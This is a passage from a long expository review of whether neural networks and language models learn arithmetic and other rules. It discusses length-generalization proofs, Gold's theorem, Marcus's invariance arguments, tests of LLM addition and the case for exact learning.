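new h = A[x]·h, symbol to write = argmax B[x]·h, move = argmax C[x]·h.

The network learns separate matrices A[x], B[x] and C[x] for each symbol x, and argmax picks the option with the highest score. The controller has a fixed size, and the grid holds whatever grows with the input.

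| Task | Training traces | Most digits per number in training | Most digits in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 | 5,000 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 | 5,000 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 |

Several, but not all, training runs reached these limits on both the random and the repeated-digit tests. To pass, a network must match every action of the expert, including the decision to stop. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s takes 50,070,010 actions, so a pass is strong evidence of reliability on that sum. It is much weaker evidence of reliability on the long carry chains that these tests mostly leave out.

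The researchers' expert for binary addition has 11 internal states. They also built a quus by hand, a faulty controller with 14 states that takes the same actions as the expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. Even a training set with every possible trace for numbers of up to three digits couldn't rule it out. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent the faulty controller, yet most of them passed the tests at full length. Training seems to favor rules that continue to work on longer numbers, but the researchers leave open why it does and how reliably.

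### Proofs about extracted controllers

To go beyond tests, Papazov and colleagues turned the trained networks into explicit controllers with few states. One method runs the network on random inputs and records its hidden states. It groups states within ε of each other and draws a diagram of which group follows which. If the diagram contains contradictions, the method halves ε and starts again. The other method applies to networks whose matrices consist of probabilities. Further training pushes these probabilities toward 0 or 1, and the most likely option then becomes the controller's rule.

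Each proof matches the controller's states and the contents of the grid to phases of the school algorithm. The match holds at the start, and the proof shows that every transition that can occur preserves it and has the controller take the same action as the expert. By induction, the controller and the expert take the same actions on numbers of any length and stop at the same time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote eight such proofs, and the researchers verified them, using a program to check the finite lists of transitions. The proofs cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, for numbers of unequal length and with leading zeros. They also cover a controller that simulates any Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, on any nonempty string of binary digits. The network behind one version had trained on 75 traces from five programs.

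These proofs are about the extracted controllers, and Papazov and colleagues need further assumptions to apply them to the networks. For the first method, they assume that no further input would ever change the diagram. They found that one diagram stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports the assumption but is again a finite test. Some long input might still lead a network to a hidden state that belongs to none of the groups.

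For the second method, they assume that the hidden state always stays within a distance ε of the corresponding exact state, on every valid input and at every step. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the state is exact, and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. The network takes the same actions as the extracted controller if

μ > ε + 2ρ.

The margin argument from modular addition applies here too, but one ε now has to hold over runs of unlimited length, and a small error per step doesn't guarantee that. In one experiment, the probabilities of the second most likely options fell to about 10⁻⁷. If that much moved into wrong states at each step and never returned, the total over 50 million steps would be about 5, while the hidden state's entries sum to only 1. Longer training reduced these probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the computer can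 store, but not to zero. The recursive network of Cai and colleagues avoids this buildup of error because every call resets its hidden state.

Users who need the guarantee can run the extracted controller in place of the network, since the proof then applies without these assumptions.

### Gold's theorem

Papazov and colleagues chose to train on traces partly because of a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. In Gold's setting, a learner receives the inputs and outputs of an unknown function one pair at a time and names a program after each pair. It identifies the function in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the same correct program. Gold proved that no single learner can do this for every computable function, even if it chooses the inputs.

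To see why, suppose such a learner exists and is given zeros as the function's outputs. It must eventually output a program that predicts zero for the next input, because the function might be zero from then on. The next output is then set to 1, which makes the program wrong, and the outputs after it return to zero. Repeating this produces a computable function on which the learner is wrong infinitely often.

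Narrower classes of functions are easier to learn. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that Gold also showed a learner can succeed whenever it can list all the candidates as programs that always halt. The learner names the first program on the list that fits the data so far. This works because only finitely many wrong programs come before the first correct one, and each of them eventually conflicts with some example. The two results are consistent because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that halt on every input.

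Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that traces make the full problem solvable in the limit. A learner can compare a candidate controller with a trace one action at a time, so it never has to wait for a program to finish that may run forever.

Gold's impossibility result doesn't apply to addition alone. One class of functions contains plus and every quus-like function with a finite threshold. A learner can identify any function in this class in the limit by outputting plus until it receives a sum that differs from ordinary addition, then switching to the matching quus. But if the function is plus, no finite set of sums can confirm it, because the threshold might lie just beyond them.

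### Whether any length is long enough

For some restricted kinds of network, testing every input up to a certain length is enough to determine the network's behavior on all longer inputs. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and tracks only which of its n states it is in. Chen and colleagues show that testing all strings of length up to 2n − 2 is enough to tell any two such automata apart.

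An automaton can check binary sums column by column with three states: no carry, carry and mistake found. Each column has eight possible combinations of two input bits and an answer bit. If we know that a network acts as an automaton with at most three states, and it judges all 4,681 strings of up to four columns correctly, then it is correct at every length. With up to ten states, the test would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ strings. A recurrent network that stores 256 single-precision numbers could have as many as 2⁸¹⁹² states, so the test is impractical unless we can show that the network uses only a few of them.

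Chen and colleagues also prove that a bound on the length can be computed exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions stand for the same rule. Controllers on an unlimited grid fail this condition. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two of them and calculate a length up to which agreement guarantees agreement everywhere. For example, two controllers can simulate a program for as many steps as the input is long, and act differently only if the program has halted by then. An algorithm that calculated such a length for them could be used to decide whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general. The proofs for the extracted controllers are possible because each uses the details of a particular controller.

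For transformers, whether a computable bound exists depends on the precision of their arithmetic. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that none exists for transformers with two or more layers if precision inside the attention mechanism grows with the length of the input. If the precision is fixed, as it is on real hardware, a computable bound exists, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the shortest program that describes the transformer's behavior.

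*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit length C for fixed-precision transformers without position codes. If two of them agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings. This holds because such a transformer behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times, and a string of length C is long enough to show every change.

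Checking all those strings is rarely possible, since even C = 100 gives about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary strings. Henry and colleagues therefore also prove a statistical version. For C = 100, if two of these transformers disagree on at most 1% of random binary strings of up to 271 symbols, they disagree on less than 3% for any greater maximum length. This extends a sampled result to all lengths but still allows errors at each of them.

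Even when a bound exists, training may need too much data to benefit from it. In principle, transformers could learn to tell whether a string with at most k a's contains an even number of them. In experiments, they fail on longer strings even for k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. Their bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking whether a string has more than k a's.

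The bounds for fixed-precision transformers don't help with addition. The automaton that checks sums has to switch back and forth between carry and no carry, and a transformer that can never return to an earlier state can't do this indefinitely. So no transformer of this kind can check binary sums of every length in a single pass, however well it does on the lengths tested.

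## Whether correct answers everywhere show that a rule was learned

A network proven to give the right answer on every input in its domain meets a standard that a complete lookup table also meets. For addition modulo 113, the table stores 12,769 answers, one for each pair of inputs, so it satisfies every identity that is true of this addition. Yet most people would say that the table retrieves answers and doesn't use a rule.

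### Two accounts of learning a rule

On one account, learning a rule only means computing the right function. A complete table of sums modulo 113 then meets the definition of having learned addition modulo 113 as fully as any system can. This account suits users because they get the right answer every time, regardless of how the system computes it.

The other account also requires a certain way of computing the answers, or an ability to extend the rule to new cases. A table has neither. If a fault changes its entry for 57 + 68, the other entries stay the same, because nothing connects them. The table also has no answer for a symbol it doesn't list. People can disagree about whether the table uses a rule even though we know which function it computes. Kripke's quus example raises a different problem, because the doubt there is about which function fits the past answers.

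Philosophers discuss a similar choice for language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that a model that memorizes can still represent the world if representing only means carrying information. If representing requires robust models or humanlike reasoning, memorization may rule it out.

Rocha and colleagues hold a strong version of the second account, since they require a computation to have the same structure as the process behind the data. But a computation with that structure can still fail on new cases. Tensor Logic, which meets their standard, expresses logical rules as operations on arrays of numbers. It applies its rules exactly to a fixed set of entities, but it can't apply them to a new entity without additional machinery.

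A network's size can sometimes rule out a lookup table. Storing 12,769 arbitrary residues takes about 87,000 bits, the capacity of about 2,700 single-precision weights. A smaller network that is right on every pair can't be storing each answer separately, so it must use some regularity of addition. For numbers of up to ten digits, a table would need 10²⁰ entries, far more than any existing network could hold. Correct answers on every pair in a large domain are therefore strong evidence against a table, although many other procedures remain possible.

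Correct answers on every input in a domain can't show whether a network extends a rule to new cases, because the domain has no new cases left to test. To test this, researchers have to withhold something from training, such as a symbol.

### Marcus's argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 1998, and again in the 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, that a standard kind of network can't extend certain rules to new symbols. These rules, which Marcus called universally quantified one-to-one mappings, apply to every value of a variable and give each value its own result. The simplest example is copying, f(x) = x. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, give the example of the English past tense, where speakers who have never heard the invented verb "blicket" readily produce "blicketed".

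Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, describe Marcus's 1998 test. A network receives a five-digit binary number and must output it unchanged. Its training examples are all even, so the last digit is always 0. People who learn from such examples usually copy odd numbers without trouble, but standard networks fail.

Mitchell and Bowers trained a standard one-layer network to copy five-digit binary numbers, using only the 16 even ones. It copied all of these correctly but only 12% of the 16 odd ones, on average over 100 runs. This happens because each training step changes the weight on an input in proportion to that input. The last input is 0 in every training example, so its weights never change, however well the network learns to copy a 1 in the other four positions. Marcus called this training independence.

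### The invariance theorem

In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari (2016) turned this kind of argument into a theorem. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) simplified it and extended it to more learners in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*.

In their example, a learner is told that the two-letter words AA, GG and LL are good and that AG, LM and GL are bad. No training word contains Y or Z. Most people would presumably say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although Tupper and Shahriari didn't know of anyone who had run this exact experiment.

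Let D be the training data and L(D, w) the rating that the learner gives to a word w after training on D. Let τ be a transformation of words, and let τ(D) be the data with every word transformed and every rating kept. The theorem has two conditions:

1. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so transforming the training words and the test word together doesn't change the rating.
2. τ(D) = D, so the transformation leaves the training data as it was.

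It follows that

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first step uses condition 2 and the second uses condition 1. The learner therefore gives w and τ(w) the same rating.

In the example, let τ swap Y and Z whenever either is the second letter, so that YY becomes YZ. Condition 2 holds because no training word contains Y or Z. Condition 1 depends on how the network receives the letters.

In a one-hot encoding, each letter is a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 everywhere else. A word is then a list of 52 numbers, and the network's first layer has a separate set of weights for each letter in each position. Given YY, the layer adds the weights for "Y first" to those for "Y second". Given YZ, it adds the weights for "Y first" to those for "Z second". Training always multiplied the weights for "Y second" and "Z second" by 0, so both sets still have their random starting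 values. (If training also shrinks all weights to keep them small, it shrinks both sets equally.)

One trained network may rate YY above YZ, but another is just as likely to do the opposite. Over many training runs, the average ratings are the same. Adding layers doesn't help, because the later layers receive only the sums from the first.

Both teams tested this on networks trained with the 24 words from AA to XX and 48 random mismatched words. In Tupper and Shahriari's experiment, networks with one hidden layer gave AA a score close to 1, but YY and ZZ scored only about 0.3, and the mismatched words with Y or Z scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Networks with two or three hidden layers did no better.

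Brugiapaglia and colleagues also gave each letter a random 26-bit code containing three 1s. With these codes, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though far from perfectly. Y is partly familiar to the network in this case, because each of its three active bits has about a 95% chance of also being active in some trained letter. With random codes at right angles to each other, for which the theorem holds, the networks again failed to generalize.

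The theorem therefore applies to a combination of learner, encoding and training data, and doesn't limit what a network can compute. A network trained on all 676 two-letter words could rate every one correctly. But so could a lookup table, and no two-letter words would be left to test whether the network would have generalized.

### Networks that extend a rule to unseen words

Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position. Mitchell and Bowers used one for Marcus's copying task, so whatever it learned about copying the first four digits also applied to the fifth. It copied every odd number correctly.

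Mitchell and Bowers also took up an experiment that Marcus and colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants heard three-word sequences with a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"), and later paid more attention to the unfamiliar pattern, even when all the words were new. Mitchell and Bowers trained networks to tell the two patterns apart and tested them on sequences of unseen words. A standard network got 45% right, no better than guessing, and a convolutional one got 100%.

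The convolutional network used the same weights for every word, so it could learn only how to respond to the positions in which a word occurs, regardless of which word it is. A word in first and third position indicates ABA, and a word in second and third position indicates ABB.

Sharing weights in this way breaks condition 1 of the theorem. A transformer also shares weights, because it normally uses the same list of numbers for a symbol in any position. Exchanging Y and Z everywhere is then still a harmless relabeling, but exchanging them only in second place is not. The theorem implies that such a transformer gives YY and ZZ the same average rating, and likewise YZ and ZY. It allows YY and YZ to get different ratings.

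These results refute the claim that no neural network can extend a rule to unseen symbols. Rocha and colleagues object that every known fix works only because a person built the right structure into the network. This is true of the networks designed by Mitchell and Bowers, who first worked out which changes leave each task the same and then chose the weight sharing to match. Their experiments don't show that a network can discover such a structure by itself.

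Gray's transformers had less help from similar examples when they computed the sum modulo 2 of a three-bit pattern withheld from training. Methods that rely on similar examples must fail here because changing any one bit changes whether the sum is odd, so all three of the pattern's nearest neighbors have the opposite answer. For example, 111 gives 1, but 110, 101 and 011 give 0.

The networks learned the missing answer in 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes through the data. Gray then trained longer on the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The only clue to the missing answer was its effect on later rows of bits. Gray calculated that two rows of predictions are enough to determine it, but one row gives no information about it. On a related rule, networks trained to predict only one row ahead failed in all ten runs.

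Gray's result is consistent with the theorem because the training data included both symbols, 0 and 1, in every position and contained enough information to determine the missing answer. The result shows that transformers can go beyond similarity to training examples, which many critics had doubted. It doesn't resolve Marcus's harder case, in which the training data contain no evidence at all about a symbol.

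### Signs of commutativity and of zero

In January 2026, Kvinge and colleagues published the most direct search for algebraic concepts inside trained networks. They trained networks on addition modulo 100 and other group operations, then looked for signs that the networks treated commutativity, the identity element (zero, for addition) and subgroups as special.

A high consistency rate for commutativity isn't enough to show that a network learned the rule, because any network that answers correctly has one. The researchers therefore added a control, equal-value consistency, which measures how often the network gives the same answer to two sums with the same correct answer, such as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. If the network treats reversed sums like any other pair with the same correct answer, its answers to 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 should agree no more often than its answers to 3 + 4 and 5 + 2.

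In five transformers trained on addition modulo 100, both rates dropped early in training and later rose to nearly 1. The rate for reversed sums dropped less and recovered sooner. The networks' internal activity was also more alike for reversed sums than for other sums with the same answer. Some of this probably comes from the architecture. A transformer represents 3 by the same numbers in both positions, apart from a position marker, so its representations of 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are similar from the start.

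The agreement between a network's answers to g + h and h + g, for an element g withheld from training, is weaker evidence. It was above 1%, the rate expected from two independent guesses among 100 answers. But a network that prefers some answers would also exceed 1% without any notion of commutativity. Guesses spread evenly over only 20 answers, for example, would agree 5% of the time. A better control would compare g + h with k + g for different h and k. Kvinge and colleagues describe each test as weak evidence and conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

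The researchers found no sign that the networks recognized zero. Accuracy on sums with zero rose along with accuracy on all other sums. They point out that a special rule for zero would help with only 199 of the 10,000 sums modulo 100.

The networks' failure to answer g + 0 for a withheld g is better evidence about how the symbols were encoded than about whether the networks learned the identity, because the invariance theorem suggests that this test was nearly impossible to pass. Suppose t elements never occur as inputs in training and the network has separate weights for input symbols and for answers. Exchanging two of the missing symbols, g and g′, leaves the training data unchanged, so the learner must be just as likely to answer g to g′ + 0 as to g + 0. This holds for every pair of missing symbols, so the chances of getting each of the t sums right add up to at most 1. With ten missing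 elements, the average accuracy can't exceed 10%, whatever the network has learned about zero.

The search for subgroups is the most directly relevant to whether a network is only a lookup table. A subgroup is a part of a group that is closed under the operation, such as the even numbers modulo 100 under addition. Kvinge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. These classifiers generally did better than ones trained for random sets of the same size. However, results varied between runs, and for some accurate networks the classifiers did little better than guessing.

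In networks trained on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, researchers could usually detect the subgroup when learning the operation took more than 100 passes, but not when it took 20 to 50. Networks that give the same correct answers can therefore differ in how much algebraic structure researchers can find inside them.

### The same multiplication in different coordinates

Someone who knows a rule can often apply it in a new notation. In August 2026, *From Symmetry to Invariance* (Zhang and Zhang) tested this with multiplication in a field of eight elements, a number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication, and division by anything except zero.

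We can write each element as three bits that mark which members of a chosen basis to add. Adding any element to itself gives 0, and α is an element with α³ = 1 + α. With the basis 1, α, α², the product 010 × 001 means α · α² = α³ = 1 + α, so the answer is 110. With the basis 1, α, α + α², the same strings mean α(α + α²) = α² + α³ = 1 + α + α², so the answer is 101. Changing the basis can therefore change the table of strings without changing how the elements multiply.

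There are 168 bases. Squaring every member of a basis gives another basis with the same multiplication table, so the bases fall into 56 groups of three. Zhang and Zhang trained small transformers on two bases from each group and tested them on the third. The table shows how often the networks multiplied correctly, depending on what they received besides the two strings.

| Extra information | Training bases | Held-out bases |
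|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| A label for the group | 100% | 100% |
| The basis, written as nine bits | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| An identifier worked out from the basis | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Always giving the most common answer for each pair of strings would score 34.4%. The perfect score with a label is not evidence that the networks learned a rule, because the test questions in that case were identical to training questions and a lookup table would have scored just as well. The networks that received the basis as nine bits failed even on their training bases, so they never learned a multiplication that could transfer.

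In the last row, a network learned to predict the squared version of a basis and was right on 99.6% of held-out bases. Applying it twice gives the other two members of the group. An ordinary program then picked the first of the three in a fixed order and looked up its identifier, which a second network used to multiply. When Zhang and Zhang instead trained a network to identify the group directly, it was right on every training basis but only at chance, 1.8%, on the others.

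The network could transfer squaring because the same operation applies to every basis, whereas the group names are arbitrary. But the researchers chose squaring and wrote the steps after it. The held-out bases also involved no new multiplication tables, and the method was less reliable in a field of 16 elements.

### Swapped digits and reversed sums

Language models have seen so much text that it is hard to withhold a digit from them, so researchers change the notation in the prompt instead. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models released in 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their 100,000 sums used numbers up to 2⁶⁴, a range with far too many possible pairs to store in a table.

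Accuracy with ordinary digits ranged from 73.8% to 99.8%. When the researchers replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, accuracy fell to 7.5% or less. Stating the rules of addition in the prompt lowered performance by about 29%. Further training on sums improved accuracy with digits. This improvement mostly didn't carry over to the symbols, although reinforcement learning helped somewhat.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule. The drop shows that the models can't apply whatever they do with digits to an unfamiliar notation. But a pocket calculator, which adds by a fixed algorithm, would also fail the test because it has no keys for the new symbols. The test also requires a model to learn ten new symbols from one prompt and keep them apart, so a model could fail for reasons other than addition.

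They also counted pairs for which a model got only one of A + B and B + A right. Some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did this for about 20% of 50,000 pairs. This number needs a control like that of Kvinge and colleagues. If a model is right on 89% of sums and its errors are unrelated, it will get exactly one of the two orders right in 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%, of pairs. Unless the count clearly differs from this expected rate, it shows only that the model makes errors, which is already clear from its accuracy, and nothing about how the model treats the order.

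In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used words as digits. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. They tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, and two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1. GPT-4o and v3 always treated the task as addition. The two reasoning models, o1 and r1, sometimes didn't, and o1 sometimes answered the question about France. This is a failure to follow the prompt's instructions and gives little evidence about whether o1 can add.

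*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a simpler test, without new notation, in which models were given 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers for every model without code execution, including the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under these conditions, the models did not add correctly over the whole domain, so they don't meet even the first account's standard for learning a rule. All the models in these three studies are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the best current ones.

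### Heuristics that add up to a rule

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether language models that add correctly use structured, algorithm-like procedures or simple pattern matching. The paper reports that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, information about different parts of the task became readable at different layers. This fits a procedure with several stages, but information can be readable in a layer without the model using it.

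*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) belongs to the second camp and describes the models' method as a "bag of heuristics". A combination of rough rules can be exact, even though the name suggests something unreliable. Suppose that one heuristic finds the last digit of 38 + 47, which is 5, and another places the sum between 80 and 89. Only 85 fits both. If both heuristics worked for every pair of two-digit numbers, together they would add every such pair correctly. Researchers use the word "algorithm" for what the small networks that add modulo a prime do, although those networks also combine several signals, each of which barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones.

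It is difficult to make each heuristic right every time. A model has to get the carry right to place 38 + 41 between 70 and 79, and 38 + 42 between 80 and 89. Baeumel and colleagues proposed that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look one column ahead to predict the carry, a heuristic that fails in such cases when the numbers are longer. They also found that models do worse as the number of terms in a sum grows. They attribute this to the same heuristic, because looking one column ahead then determines the carry less often. A defender of the first account can accept the objection that this heuristic gives wrong answers without asking how a rule should look inside a network.

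### Right predictions and wrong statements of the rule

People who have learned a rule can often state it, so one might ask the model to state the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) did this in October 2026 with three models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B) and one from January 2025 (Mistral Small 24B). Each model received 100 or 200 labeled examples. Each example had seven or eight attributes with values of low, medium or high, and a hidden rule using at most four of those attributes determined its label. The researchers made sure that only one rule fitted all the examples.

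The models predicted the labels of new examples with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers applied the rules the models stated, accuracy was only 50% to 63%. The stated rules reversed about a third of the correct predictions. No model named exactly the right attributes, and on average the models listed between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes, which was nearly all of those available.

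Liu and colleagues compared each stated rule with the true one on every possible input where practical, and otherwise on a fixed sample of up to 4,096 inputs. The two rules almost never matched. The models did much better when given the true rule and asked only to apply it, so most of their difficulty was in finding or stating the rule.

The experiment shows that the stated rules can't account for the models' predictions. It isn't an example of a model answering every input correctly without having learned a rule, because these models got at least 17% of the new labels wrong and so had not learned the function either.

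Conversely, a model can state a rule correctly and still not use it to answer questions. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, only to state rules of one type. It then stated 96% of new rules correctly, but its prediction accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, the level of guessing. Training on both tasks together brought it to 97% on rules and 98% on predictions.

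## Arguments for and against demanding correctness on every input

In June 2025, György and colleagues argued that when a task has clear rules, as in deductive reasoning or algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic, researchers should aim for correct answers on all inputs, which they call exact learning. In these tasks, every well-formed question has a definite set of right answers, and one wrong step can make the conclusion wrong.

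György and colleagues argue that the developer of a general-purpose system can't know which distribution of inputs its users will produce, so a low average error under one distribution isn't enough. The developer would need a guarantee for every distribution, which amounts to a guarantee for every input. Developers usually test a model, find a weak spot, add training data and test again. György and colleagues take this cycle as a sign that developers already want correctness on every input but are pursuing it with methods designed to reduce average error. The failures they cite come from models released by early 2025. They admit that newer models often fix the reported failures, but they expect people to keep finding new ones of the same kind.

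### Learning with queries

The idea of exact learning comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which studies learners that can ask a teacher questions about an unknown rule, for example the rule for which of two poker hands wins. A membership query asks about a single case, such as whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks. An equivalence query proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher then either confirms that the rule is right in every case or gives a counterexample, here the twos against the jacks. To succeed, the learner must stop and name a rule that is exactly right.

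Angluin compared this with a weaker standard, probably approximately correct learning, in which the learner receives random labeled examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule with a low error rate. A learner designed for equivalence queries can meet the weaker standard by testing each proposed rule on a batch of random examples. For an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 369 examples are enough for the first proposal, and each later batch needs about 69 more than the one before. As with the 3/n bound, no number of random examples reduces the guaranteed error rate to zero.

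Correctness on every input can be much harder to achieve than a low error rate. Suppose the rule accepts a single string of 20 bits, like a password. If the learner can propose only single strings, it may need 1,048,575 equivalence queries, because each wrong guess may rule out just one string. Under the weaker standard, a learner that has seen enough examples without finding the password can guess any string it hasn't seen. It can be wrong only on that string and the password, which are both probably rare, so its error rate is probably low.

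Someone testing a trained network usually has no teacher who can answer equivalence queries. Answering one takes an exhaustive check or a proof.

### Two rules that random examples can't separate

György and colleagues show that the same gap exists for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest learned functions. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers 1 if the total is at least zero. Let the input be d bits, and read the first half as a whole number L and the second half as a whole number R. Now consider two rules:

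answer 1 if L ≥ R, or answer 1 if L > R.

Both rules are linear classifiers. With powers of 2 as weights, the weighted sum can be L − R for the first rule and L − R − 1 for the second. The rules disagree only when L = R, which has probability p = 2^(−d/2) for random inputs.

If none of the n training examples is a tie, the examples look the same under both rules. The learner then has no way to tell which rule produced them, so whatever it outputs is wrong for at least one of the two. The probability of seeing no ties is

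(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1 − np.

When n is below 1/(2p), this is more than 1/2, so the learner fails on at least one of the rules with probability at least 1/4. For d = 100, this holds for any n below 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion examples.

A learner that picks the wrong rule has an error rate of only about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which no practical random test would detect, but it gets all 2⁵⁰ ties wrong, including 7 ≥ 7. Reaching a fixed low error rate is far easier than getting every input right, because the number of random examples needed grows only roughly in proportion to d.

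This argument does not exclude a learner that favors the right rule from the start. György and colleagues exclude that possibility for learners that treat both labels alike and all input positions alike, as ordinary fully connected networks do with the usual random starting weights. Flipping every label and exchanging L and R turns the rule L ≥ R into L > R. Such a learner must therefore do equally well on both rules, so it fails on each with probability at least 1/4. The invariance theorem about unseen letters uses the same kind of symmetry.

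The bound applies to random examples, but a teacher who knows the rule can choose to include ties. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin learner, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, can learn any linear classifier on d bits from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples (202 for d = 100). But the examples must suit both the rule and the learner, and a network trained on so few would probably do badly.

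Another remedy is to train the network on written-out reasoning steps. György and colleagues did this with a transformer on small logic puzzles. It scored 100% on puzzles generated in the same way as the training data but 99.9% on puzzles generated differently, so it had not learned to solve every puzzle.

Other researchers have pursued the same goal. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) applies Angluin's criterion to arithmetic learned by gradient descent, the usual training method. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain graph algorithms can be learned exactly, though its theory describes infinitely wide networks.

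### When a low error rate is enough

Critics can reply that most users need only good average performance. *The New Associationism* (2026) holds that deep learning's successes vindicate the statistical approach, which finds and exploits patterns in data. György and colleagues accept that this approach may eventually remove the embarrassing mistakes, or even lead to exact learning. But they argue that as people let AI systems act more independently, even an unlikely mistake becomes unacceptable if it could be catastrophic.

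That answer applies only to uses with such stakes. If a shop knows what sums its tills will have to do and what a mistake costs, the average error is the right thing to measure. Long chains of reasoning need a much lower error rate, but it need not be zero. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. With one error in a billion steps, the chain succeeds 99.9999% of the time.

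Suppose an adder fails on just one of the 10²⁰ pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits. At a billion random sums a second, it would make a mistake about once in 3,200 years. The claim that it adds every pair correctly is false, but few users would care unless the bad pair were 0 + 0 or an attacker could find and exploit it. A tiny share of bad inputs is therefore reassuring only if there is also reason to think users will rarely encounter them.

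György and colleagues also note that with exactness, designers don't have to decide which failures are acceptable. This is a real advantage, but its value depends on how many more resources it takes to build an exact system.

### Calculators and proof checkers

A language model doesn't need to add if it can call a calculator. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) points out that in such a system the tool carries out the task and the network doesn't do the reasoning. The combined system may add correctly even if the network has not learned addition, which is enough for most users.

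The model still has to pass every pair of numbers to the calculator unchanged and copy the result back. Copying is easier than adding because no digit depends on another, but someone also has to check that the model copies correctly for every pair. Sato warns that the model may also skip the calculator for small numbers or to make fewer calls.

György and colleagues consider similar proposals for harder problems. In formal mathematics, a learned model can generate proof steps while an exact program checks them. A bad step slows the search but can't produce a false proof. But if the problem is stated in ordinary language, another learned model has to translate it into symbolic form, and a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. They cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that didn't.

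### A standard that is hard to check

György and colleagues concede that exact learning is very hard to verify, and they hope for better verification methods and networks designed to be easier to verify. They also argue that exact learning is worth adopting as a goal even when nobody can confirm that a network has achieved it. That is a fair reason to choose one training method over another, but it doesn't show that a particular network is correct on every input.

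Design can help, as in the recursive adder of Cai and colleagues, where a finite check of one call covered numbers of every length. *Sketchpad* (2026) brings a similar approach to arithmetic with a small pretrained vision-language model. It certifies the margins between the model's scores on the system that will run it, so that small numerical differences don't change the answers. The paper also describes an earlier project in which each step depended only on a fixed prompt and two neighboring symbols, so the researchers could check a pretrained model on all 1,857 rules of a universal system (one that can carry out any computation). As with the recursive adder, people have to design the surrounding procedure and prove that it works.

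### Questions without a settled answer

György and colleagues don't demand exactness on tasks where only data define the right answer, such as recognizing images or speech. For example, no rule determines whether an ambiguous handwritten mark is a 1 or a 7.

They also limit the demand to well-formed questions. They acknowledge that questions in ordinary language are rarely fully specific, but don't consider this a fundamental problem. The limit does create a loophole, because a developer could call a question ill-formed after the model gets it wrong. To prevent this, someone has to decide before the test which questions are well-formed.

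Many tasks combine both kinds of problem. Suppose a system adds two handwritten ten-digit numbers and reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It reads all twenty digits correctly only 82% of the time, so making the addition exact can't raise its reliability much above that.

### Requiring the right structure

Rocha and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion in September 2026. They claim that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if it computes a representation structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The model's parts and operations must map onto those of the process in a way that preserves the process's relations on every valid input. This agreement must hold by construction, not because training fitted the model to some region of the inputs.

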